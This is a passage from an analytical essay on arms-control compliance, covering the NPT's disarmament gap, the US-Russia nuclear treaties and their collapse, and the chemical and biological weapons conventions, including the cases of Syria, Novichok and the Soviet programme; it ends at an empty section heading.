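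The last draft called for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions" instead of negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) pointed out that Article VI already required more than this. The draft still supported the test ban treaty, despite American objections. It would also have made the nuclear-weapon states discuss their national reports with other parties in the next review period.

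The conference produced no document because of the dispute over Iran, but a compromise on Iran would have done little for disarmament. By the last day, many of the treaty's usual supporters no longer cared much whether the draft passed. The United States proposed adopting the part about improving the review process as a separate decision, but Russia and China refused. The next conference will be in 2031.

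### The nuclear-weapon states' defence

The nuclear-weapon states have argued that their record is better than critics admit. In a statement included in the Arms Control Association's *The Role of Negotiation in International Arms Control Law*, the United States says its agreements have helped cut its stockpile by 85% from its Cold War peak. A cut that large is hard to dismiss as a gesture, although some of it would probably have happened without the NPT because the Cold War ended.

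They also argue that disarmament depends on security. In the treaty's preamble, the parties say they want to ease international tension "in order to facilitate" disarmament. Ford concludes that tension has to fall first and that all countries share responsibility for reducing it. The United States later set up talks on the conditions for disarmament and presented them as a step under Article VI. *Creating the Environment for Nuclear Disarmament* (2020) examines that claim.

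Both arguments rest on the theory of deterrence, which holds that nuclear weapons prevent attacks because no enemy would risk retaliation. Some non-nuclear states also rely on deterrence. Harries recounts that in the 1960s West Germany and Japan pressed for a commitment to disarmament while also seeking assurances about American nuclear protection or a larger say in it. Because disarming while a rival cheats is dangerous, it is reasonable for a state to want a way of checking on its rivals before it disarms.

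Critics reply that the five are now doing little to create the conditions they call for. Gandenberger and colleagues found that most reductions before 2015 involved warheads in storage or no longer in service, while all five states were modernising their weapons or planning to. Since New START expired, the United States and Russia have had no agreed limits on their arsenals, for the first time since 1972. Kimball wrote in June 2026 that no nuclear-armed states were negotiating to limit or reduce their weapons, and that none of the five could credibly claim to comply with Article VI.

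This is a problem even on Ford's narrow reading, because a state that must pursue negotiations should at least be trying to start some. Each government can say it is trying. The United States has proposed talks among all five. China refuses, arguing that the country with the largest arsenal is trying to shift its responsibility onto others. Russia has offered to keep to the New START limits for another year, and both Russia and China criticize the United States for not taking the chance to negotiate a successor. Like the $100 billion climate finance goal, Article VI doesn't say how much each state must do, so every state can wait for another to act first.

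### The 2017 ban treaty

Frustrated by this stalemate, many non-nuclear states negotiated a treaty without the nuclear-armed ones. In 2016 the General Assembly voted to begin talks, and in July 2017 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans its members from possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and entered into force in January 2021, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026).

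By December 2026, 101 countries had signed or joined the Nuclear Ban Treaty, according to *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (Parke, 2026), written for the campaign that promoted the treaty. The treaty's first review conference ended that month and adopted a final declaration that calls deterrence a "dangerous fallacy". The members agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but postponed creating a trust fund to pay for that help, according to *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026).

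The negotiators of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons wrote it without the reluctant states, so they could agree on a clear ban without weakening it to win those states' support. But the treaty does not bind the countries whose weapons it is meant to eliminate. None of its members had nuclear weapons when they joined, so their compliance has not removed any warheads. Supporters hope that it will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable, as earlier treaties did for chemical weapons. Any such effect would take decades to appear and would be hard to separate from other influences.

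### Whether the gap endangers non-proliferation

Non-nuclear states have kept their side of the bargain much better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine have them. By 2010, 166 states had agreements in force for comprehensive IAEA inspections, according to CNS's *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Only North Korea has left the treaty, and very few other members have been caught seriously violating it.

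The treaty's terms probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, though many members never wanted them. Each state without nuclear weapons has a clear duty not to acquire them, inspectors check that it complies, and a state that breaks this duty may frighten its neighbours into building weapons of their own. Article VI, which contains the disarmament promise, has no comparable inspections and no penalty for delay.

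Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned in 2026 that nuclear-weapon states should not expect others to keep their promises indefinitely without progress on disarmament, as UN Geneva's *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* reported. The British minister Fred Mulley had already predicted during the negotiations that the treaty would not last "without some progress in disarmament".

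But the treaty has survived more than 50 years of complaints on this point. Harries argues that most countries without nuclear ambitions are unlikely to harm it deliberately, because they would lose the protection it gives them against their neighbours. Slow disarmament also does not seem to have been the main reason countries sought the bomb. North Korea, for example, cited American hostility when it left the treaty. Faster disarmament could even worry some American allies, who might want their own weapons if they lost American protection.

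A wave of withdrawals therefore seems less likely than a slow loss of cooperation. The clearest example concerns the additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets IAEA inspectors search more widely for hidden nuclear work, which only 102 states were applying in 2010. Brazil has refused to sign one, and its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Those states' failure to keep their disarmament promises has made Brazil's refusal easier to justify, but it may be partly an excuse, because Brazil also has commercial and military reasons to keep inspectors away from its enrichment technology.

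## Arms reduction treaties between the United States and Russia

In treaties outside the NPT, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) made promises to each other that were much more precise than Article VI. They agreed on numbers and deadlines, let each other's inspectors check compliance, and met the main targets on time. All of these treaties have since ended, the last in February 2026.

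### Warhead totals since 1986

The three usual counts of warheads differ in what they include. The total inventory includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, the usable stockpile excludes them, and the deployed count covers only warheads on missiles or at bomber bases.

The 1986 and 1999 totals below come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, the campaign group CNDP India's copy of a table by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen. They cover only the five nuclear-weapon states, but the other arsenals were very small then. The 1986 usable stockpile comes from CSIS's *Global Nuclear Warhead Totals*. The 2013 figures are estimates from Kristensen and Norris (2013), *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*. The 2026 figures come from Kristensen and Korda (2026), *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

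| Year | Total inventory | Usable stockpile | Deployed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | 70,481 | nearly 65,000 | no figure |
| 1999 | 33,859 | no figure | no figure |
| 2013 | more than 17,000 | more than 10,000 | about 4,400 |
| 2026 | 12,187 | 9,745 | 4,012 |

The total number of nuclear warheads has fallen by 83% since 1986. It is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads that they retired earlier. The usable stockpile has grown every year since it reached a low of 9,272 in 2017, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The number of deployed warheads rose by about 100 in 2025, though part of that increase comes from a new estimate of Russia's forces.

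China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620 warheads in 2025, and India, Pakistan and North Korea also added warheads. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal. SIPRI predicts in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that even the total inventory will start to rise in the coming years, because dismantlement is slowing and new deployments are speeding up.

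### The INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles could hit targets in western Europe and Russia with little or no warning, so a leader might have had only minutes to decide whether an attack was real.

Each side first declared what it had and where. The declarations listed 31 sites in the United States and 133 in the Soviet Union, and inspectors checked them all within 90 days, according to the US State Department (2001). Inspectors then watched the missiles being destroyed and made surprise visits, up to 20 a year at first. Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at a former missile plant in the other country. Over 13 years the United States carried out 851 inspections, and the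 Soviet Union and its successors carried out 540.

By the treaty's deadline of 31 May 1991, the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. The Soviet Union had thus agreed to give up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The treaty did not require either side to destroy the nuclear warheads, a limit that Kristensen and Norris describe as traditional in arms control agreements.

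The ban had no end date, but inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied this and said that American Mk-41 launchers, part of a missile defence system in Europe, broke the treaty, according to a timeline by the American group NTI (2019). The two governments could still discuss compliance in a joint commission, but neither could demand an inspection to settle the matter.

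Russia began deploying the 9M729 missile in 2017, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis*. All NATO members agreed that the missile violated the INF Treaty. Their agreement is not independent proof because they are American allies, but several of them had strong reasons to want the treaty to survive.

In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It then gave notice and left the treaty on 2 August 2019. President Trump had also complained that the treaty put the United States at a disadvantage because it did not bind China (Congressional Research Service, 2019), so the United States might have left even if Russia had complied.

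### The parallel cuts of 1991

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield. The United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land missiles, and remove tactical weapons from its ships. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, extended them in January 1992. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and both governments worried about who would control its weapons.

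The leaders made these promises without a treaty, a vote in either legislature or any inspections, which let both countries act very quickly. Negotiators had needed nine years to conclude the first treaty on cutting long-range weapons, but by the middle of 1992 the United States had brought home its ground and naval tactical weapons, and Russia had collected the tactical weapons in the other former Soviet republics.

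The United States finished dismantling its nuclear artillery shells in 2003. Russia says it has cut its tactical arsenal by three-quarters since the Soviet period, but has never published data that would let others check. American officials complained in the 2000s that Russia had not fully kept its promises on army warheads, and Western analysts believe it still has some of the warheads for short-range land missiles that Yeltsin had promised to eliminate.

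Outsiders are still unsure how many tactical warheads Russia has. American intelligence agencies put the number at 1,000 to 2,000 at the end of 2022, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates 1,794, all in storage. The parallel cuts removed thousands of weapons from the field, but nobody outside Russia can say exactly how far Russia fell short of its promises.

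### START and New START

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Both sides met these limits by the December 2001 deadline. START counted each missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads for its type, regardless of how many it actually carried. Inspectors could therefore check the limit mainly by counting missiles, but the total could differ from the true number of warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains.

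START expired in 2009. Its successor, New START, entered into force in February 2011 and gave each side seven years to reach three limits: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. It counted the warheads on each missile, so a missile with four warheads counted as four. A bomber counted as one warhead, even if its base stored a dozen bombs for it. Kristensen and colleagues' estimate that the United States has 1,670 deployed long-range warheads therefore does not imply that it broke the limit of 1,550. Tactical weapons and warheads in storage did not count toward the limit.

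Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data every six months and sent each other about 2,000 notifications a year of changes to their forces, according to Brookings' *New START at 7*. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year. An inspector could, for example, pick a missile at a base and check that it carried the declared number of warheads.

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) confirms that both countries met the limits by 5 February 2018. The 2011 figures below are from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*, and Russia's 2018 figures are from the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Meet New START Limits*. The American figures for 2018 are the combined totals in Kristensen's *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect* minus Russia's figures.

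| | Limit | US, 2011 | US, 2018 | Russia, 2011 | Russia, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,350 | 1,537 | 1,444 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 652 | 521 | 527 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 800 | 865 | 779 |

The treaty required real cuts from the United States but very few from Russia. Russia already met two of the three limits when the treaty took effect, and it had slightly more deployed missiles and bombers at the end than at the beginning.

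### How the treaties ended

Arms treaties usually let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. No court reviews the decision. The party only has to explain its reasons and give notice, which was six months for the INF Treaty and three months for New START. The NPT has a similar clause with three months' notice. The notice period gives diplomats a last chance to settle a dispute, but it is far too short for a rival to develop a new missile in response.

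The United States used a withdrawal clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had strictly limited both sides' defences against long-range missiles since 1972. The treaty was based on the theory that defences would speed up the arms race, because a country whose rival could shoot down some of its missiles would want more missiles to be sure that enough got through.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying that it needed defences against smaller hostile states and terrorists. The withdrawal was legal and was not a response to a Russian violation. The day after it took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never entered into force. In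 2018 President Putin presented new Russian weapons, including the Sarmat missile, as an answer to American missile defences.

New START broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty had no clause on suspension, and the United States called the suspension invalid. Both countries stopped exchanging data on their deployed warheads and launchers that year. Both said they would keep to the treaty's limits until 2026, but neither could verify the other's numbers by inspection.

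New START could be extended only once, for up to five years. The United States and Russia extended it in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Trump did not take up Putin's offer to keep to the main limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein discussed news reports of a six-month handshake deal to respect the limits in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). Such a deal would have run out in August.

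Lewis and Stein doubted that an informal deal could restrain either side, because it would have no inspections and no agreed definition of a deployed weapon. They suspected American submarines would start going to sea with more warheads. The United States had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each submarine to comply with New START, apparently in a way it could easily reverse.

### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

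Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. Three of the four points in their joint text, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and say their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

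The dialogue is the only step on nuclear weapons that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to. They set no date for it and did not mention limits on arsenals or talks about limits. Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that lower-level officials would stay in contact.

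The sentence about nuclear war comes from a 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev. All five nuclear-weapon states repeated it in January 2022 and also expressed a wish for progress towards a world without nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen text leaves out that wish. Russia invaded Ukraine the month after the 2022 statement. The five states have held occasional talks on nuclear matters since 2010, most recently in October 2026, but the talks have produced no concrete result on arms control.

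China has refused three-way talks on limits since Trump first proposed them in 2019, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. China has 620 warheads, while the United States has a usable stockpile of about 3,700 and Russia about 4,400, so a freeze at present levels would make China's inferiority permanent. Pakistan objects to a ban on producing fissile material for much the same reason. Equal limits at New START's level would avoid that problem, but they would allow China to go from perhaps 34 deployed warheads to 1,550, which the United States is unlikely to want.

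Inspections would also be riskier for China. A country with thousands of warheads can reveal where many of them are and still be sure of surviving an attack, but a smaller nuclear force depends more on secrecy. China has instead proposed that the nuclear-armed states promise each other never to use nuclear weapons first, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026). Such a promise would not require any state to reduce its arsenal, but nobody could verify in advance that states would keep it.

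American officials reply that China is building up quickly. SIPRI estimates that China could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as either the United States or Russia by 2030. But even if China passed 1,000 warheads by then, its stockpile would be only about a quarter the size of either country's.

There are small signs that China may be becoming more open to arms talks. Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons in exchange for a halt in China's build-up. That cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, still nearly three times as many as China has now. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) also pointed out that Xi's published remarks at the summit omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks.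 This single omission is weak evidence that China's policy has changed.

American and Chinese officials have also met quietly to discuss China's arsenal and the alleged Chinese nuclear test of 2020. CNN reported that China had proposed that the two countries visit each other's weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association's magazine (*Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026).

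### Whether states cut only what they no longer wanted

Sceptics argue that these treaties merely recorded cuts that the two governments would have made anyway. The timing of the cuts gives this argument some support. In the table by Norris and Kristensen, the American arsenal fell by 24% between 1966 and 1986, when no treaty required any reduction in warheads. It fell by 38% in three years, from 21,004 warheads in 1990 to 13,076 in 1993, before START entered into force. Between 1994 and 2001, while the two sides were carrying out START, it fell by only 16%.

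These figures are an imperfect test. START limited deployed long-range weapons, while the table also includes tactical and stored ones. Governments also began retiring weapons as soon as they had signed START, before it took effect. But the end of the Cold War was probably the largest single cause of the cuts. Kristensen and colleagues say that officials like to credit recent arms control agreements with the decline, although most of it happened in the 1990s. In the older table, a little under half of the decline in total inventories came between 1990 and 2000. The usable stockpile probably fell earlier than total inventories, since retired warheads can remain in storage for years before they are dismantled.

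New START also fits the sceptics' account fairly well. Russia had little to cut, and the United States cut to 200 warheads below the limit, so the limit did not determine its final number.

The INF Treaty is harder to explain in this way. The Soviet Union destroyed 654 SS-20s, modern mobile missiles that it had deployed over the previous decade. Four-fifths of the missiles that the United States destroyed were Pershing IIs and cruise missiles, which had begun arriving in Europe only in late 1983, after fierce protests. Both governments later wanted such missiles again. Russia built the 9M729 while the ban was still in force. *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* reported that the United States had requested nearly $100 million to develop three missile systems that the treaty prohibited, and planned to test the first in the month of its withdrawal. The treaty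 had therefore held back weapons that the military wanted, at least in the United States.

Both countries kept modernising the weapons the treaties allowed. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, and Russia has nearly finished replacing its Soviet-era long-range forces. But the new American land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over budget, and Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late. Industrial problems may therefore explain some of the restraint of recent years.

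A ceiling can still matter to a country below it, because it limits what a rival might do later. SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more warheads now that New START has expired. Russia could put more on each missile, and the United States could do the same or reactivate empty launchers. If deployments rise, some of the increase will be a reaction to China's build-up, which would have put pressure on the treaty even if it had not expired. The increase will also be harder to measure, because analysts used to rely on the two countries' treaty declarations for their figures on long-range forces.

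## The bans on chemical and biological weapons

The treaties between the United States and Russia limited nuclear weapons but left thousands in place. Two other treaties each ban a whole class of weapons for all their members. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers germs and toxins and provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers poisonous chemicals and has its own inspectors. Its members destroyed every weapon they had declared. Inspections could explain the different results, but so could other differences between the two treaties.

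### How the chemical ban works

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997 and had 193 members by 2023. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified. A new member has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it has, where it keeps them and which plants made them. It must then destroy the weapons and either destroy the plants or convert them to civilian use.

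The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that members do this. According to the OPCW, its inspectors stay at a destruction plant continuously, watch the work on closed-circuit television and examine the plant's records. They see the weapons themselves being destroyed, whereas the INF Treaty did not require states to destroy warheads.

Routine inspections also cover the civilian chemical industry, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A laboratory that keeps a little nerve agent to test gas masks faces the closest checks, while a factory that makes thousands of tonnes of phosgene gets less frequent visits. Phosgene was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Before the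 pandemic, the OPCW inspected about 240 industrial sites a year.

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. If a member suspects another of hiding something elsewhere, it can demand a challenge inspection of any place in that country at very short notice. The accused state cannot refuse, although it can cover equipment or restrict access to some rooms to protect unrelated secrets. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. A government that asks for one may have to reveal its intelligence, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

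OPCW members try to decide by consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough. A single country therefore cannot block a decision the way it can at a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Destroying the declared weapons

Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of the total. The treaty gave members ten years, until April 2007, to destroy their weapons, with smaller targets along the way. It also allowed one extension of up to five years.

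| Original deadline | Share due | United States | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2000 | 1% | On time | Reached in 2003 |
| April 2002 | 20% | On time | Reached in 2007 |
| April 2004 | 45% | Reached in 2007 | Reached in 2009 |
| April 2007, extended to April 2012 | 100% | About 90% by April 2012, finished in July 2023 | About 60% by April 2012, finished in September 2017 |

No country that declared chemical weapons finished destroying them by the original deadline of April 2007. Albania, which had only 16 tonnes, came closest, finishing less than three months late. India finished in March 2009, almost two years late. India's NACWC, the government office in charge of carrying out the treaty, writes that India finished "well before the scheduled time", but it is referring to an extended schedule.

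The United States was late mainly because destroying the weapons safely was harder and less popular than the negotiators had expected. Congress banned moving the weapons across state lines, so each of the nine storage sites needed its own plant. The army planned to burn the weapons, but people living near the depots feared the smoke. In 1996 Congress stopped the planned incinerators in Colorado and Kentucky and told the army to study other methods. The replacement plants, which neutralised the chemicals with water or other liquids, did not start work until 2015 and 2019. The Kentucky plant took four years to destroy some 500 tonnes, as The Journal reported. The cost of the whole programme rose from an estimate of about $2 billion in the 1980s to around $40 billion.

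Russia's main problem was money. Its economy shrank sharply in the 1990s, and it opened its first large destruction plant only in December 2002. The United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and other countries then helped pay for the work. As with Russia's CFC factories under the Montreal Protocol, donors chose to pay rather than accept the consequences of delay.

By 2011 it was clear that the United States and Russia would miss the extended deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention had no provision for a second extension. The other members voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let the work continue under closer reporting rather than declare the two countries in breach. This was lenient, but it kept inspectors in the plants and required each country to name a new completion date. The United States named September 2023 and finished two months early.

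Neither country gave up, probably mainly because neither wanted the weapons. In 1985, twelve years before the treaty took effect, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the American stock. The shells and rockets were old, some leaked, and even the neighbours who opposed incinerators wanted the weapons gone. Destruction also can't be reversed, so a new government could slow the work but not undo it. A climate finance donor, by contrast, has to decide every year whether to pay.

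In July 2023 the OPCW (2023) confirmed that the last declared weapon had been destroyed, 16 years after the original deadline. The declared total excludes weapons that armies abandoned in other countries, such as the large numbers that Japanese troops left in China at the end of the Second World War. The treaty makes Japan responsible for removing those in China. In November 2026 China complained that Japan had missed its deadlines, according to *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

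### Syria's hidden weapons

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States had threatened air strikes, and Russia helped arrange Syria's membership as an alternative. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships took them away in 2014, during the civil war. The work fell far behind schedule, as The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'* describes, and an American firm destroyed the last 75 cylinders in Texas in January 2016.

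President Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons. A joint UN-OPCW inquiry found that they had used sarin in April 2017 and chlorine repeatedly, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. (Countries may keep chlorine to treat water, but the treaty forbids its use as a weapon.) Russia, Assad's ally, then used its veto in the UN Security Council to end the inquiry. In June 2018 members of the OPCW, where Russia has no veto, voted to create their own team to name attackers.

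The new team has published five reports. It blamed Syrian government forces in four and the militant group Islamic State in one. In the third, it found that the Syrian air force had dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people (Arab News, *Watchdog blames Syria's air force for deadly chlorine attack*). The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. The fifth report, from January 2026, covers a 2016 chlorine attack. SNHR (2026), a Syrian human rights group, counts 222 chemical attacks in the war, so the team has investigated only a small fraction.

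The OPCW's penalties for these breaches were light. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and sites behind three attacks in 2017. Syria did nothing, and in April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote and hold office, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. It was the first time the OPCW had punished a member in this way, according to Newsday (2026). But losing a vote there matters little to a government fighting for survival. The United States also bombed Syrian military targets in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018. The UN had not approved these strikes, and some of the attacks blamed on Assad's forces came after the 2017 strike.

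Inspectors had known for years that Syria's declaration was false or incomplete. Of the 26 questions they had raised since 2014, only seven had been answered by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). But they could not find the missing weapons while Assad was in power. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government gave the inspectors documents, interviews with former weapons experts and access to new sites. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now suspects there are more than 100 others. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were the same type as those that struck Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

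In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Taha (2026), in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, reports that the Council cited the new government's cooperation. The United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, and Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that this could put the work at risk.

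### The Novichok poisonings

In March 2018 a nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The British government identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, and asked the OPCW to check. Inspectors took their own samples and sent them to two laboratories, which confirmed the British result. That summer the same agent killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. The OPCW investigated that poisoning too, and laboratories found that one sample was 97–98% pure (OPCW, 2018).

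Such purity suggests a skilled laboratory but does not show whose it was. The OPCW did not assign blame. The case against Russia rests on British police work and intelligence. A British public inquiry concluded in 2025 that President Putin had authorised the attack. Russia denies this.

Less than six months before the Novichok attack in Salisbury, the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. That confirmation did not cover Novichoks, because Russia had never declared any. An assassin needs only a few grams, and no inspection system could reliably find so little in a country of Russia's size. The first public evidence of the Novichok programme came from an insider, the chemist Vil Mirzayanov, in 1992.

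Most of the penalties came from individual governments. Britain and its allies expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats in 2018. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven people and two Russian institutes, which it links both to Novichok and to the toxin it says killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024 (ABC News, *UK sanctions Russian labs and people over chemical weapons*, 2026). The OPCW's members added Novichoks to the treaty's most tightly controlled list in 2019. They have not suspended Russia as they suspended Syria, but by late 2025 they had declined to elect it to the Executive Council three times in a row, according to Particle News.

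### The biological ban and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, sponsored by the Soviet Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, entered into force in 1975. Members may keep germs and toxins only in types and amounts suited to peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. They do not have to declare their laboratories or admit inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. Since 1987 members have promised to exchange yearly reports on their research, but many do not send them, and nobody checks the reports' accuracy.

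The negotiators left out inspections partly because the Soviet Union refused to allow foreign inspectors. The United States accepted this because it had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969. President Nixon's advisers thought the weapons were slow and unpredictable and added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the United States seemed to risk little even if others cheated.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories set up in the 1970s that officially made medicines and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom did not know its real purpose.

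The first strong evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a leak from a nearby military laboratory, but they could not visit the site, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

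Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited several Soviet sites in early 1991, but their hosts hid equipment and avoided questions. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty and ordered it to stop. That September, Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its facilities, and gained the right to visit American and British ones. The visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The US government still accuses Russia of having an offensive biological programme, which Russia denies.

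### The failure of the 2001 protocol

After Yeltsin's admission, countries in the biological weapons ban tried to add the checks it lacked. Negotiations began in 1995, and by spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft protocol of about 200 pages. Under the draft, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories and allowed occasional visits to them. A new organisation could also have investigated suspicious outbreaks and sites.

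In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes could not make it acceptable. American officials argued that the visits would not catch cheats, because a weapons programme can look like legitimate research. They also said that inspectors might expose military defences and drug companies' trade secrets. Many countries, including close American allies, had been ready to work from the text. Others had strong reservations, so the talks might have failed even with American support. Because the group worked by consensus, the American refusal was enough to end them. That December the United States proposed formally closing the negotiations, and the members suspended their review conference for a year.

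The American objections had some merit. The visits in the draft were weaker than the OPCW's inspections, and biological work is harder to judge from equipment and records than chemical work. But inspectors can be useful even if they might miss a cheat, because hiding a programme from them costs money and creates more chances for mistakes. The United States also offered no comparable alternative.

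Members of the Biological Weapons Convention started a new working group in 2022, with verification among its topics, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. It was still meeting in December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the treaty had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). President Trump said in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban with the help of an AI verification system. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) calls for new measures that also cover threats to agriculture and equipment, which would give an already slow negotiation more to settle.

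### Whether inspections made the difference

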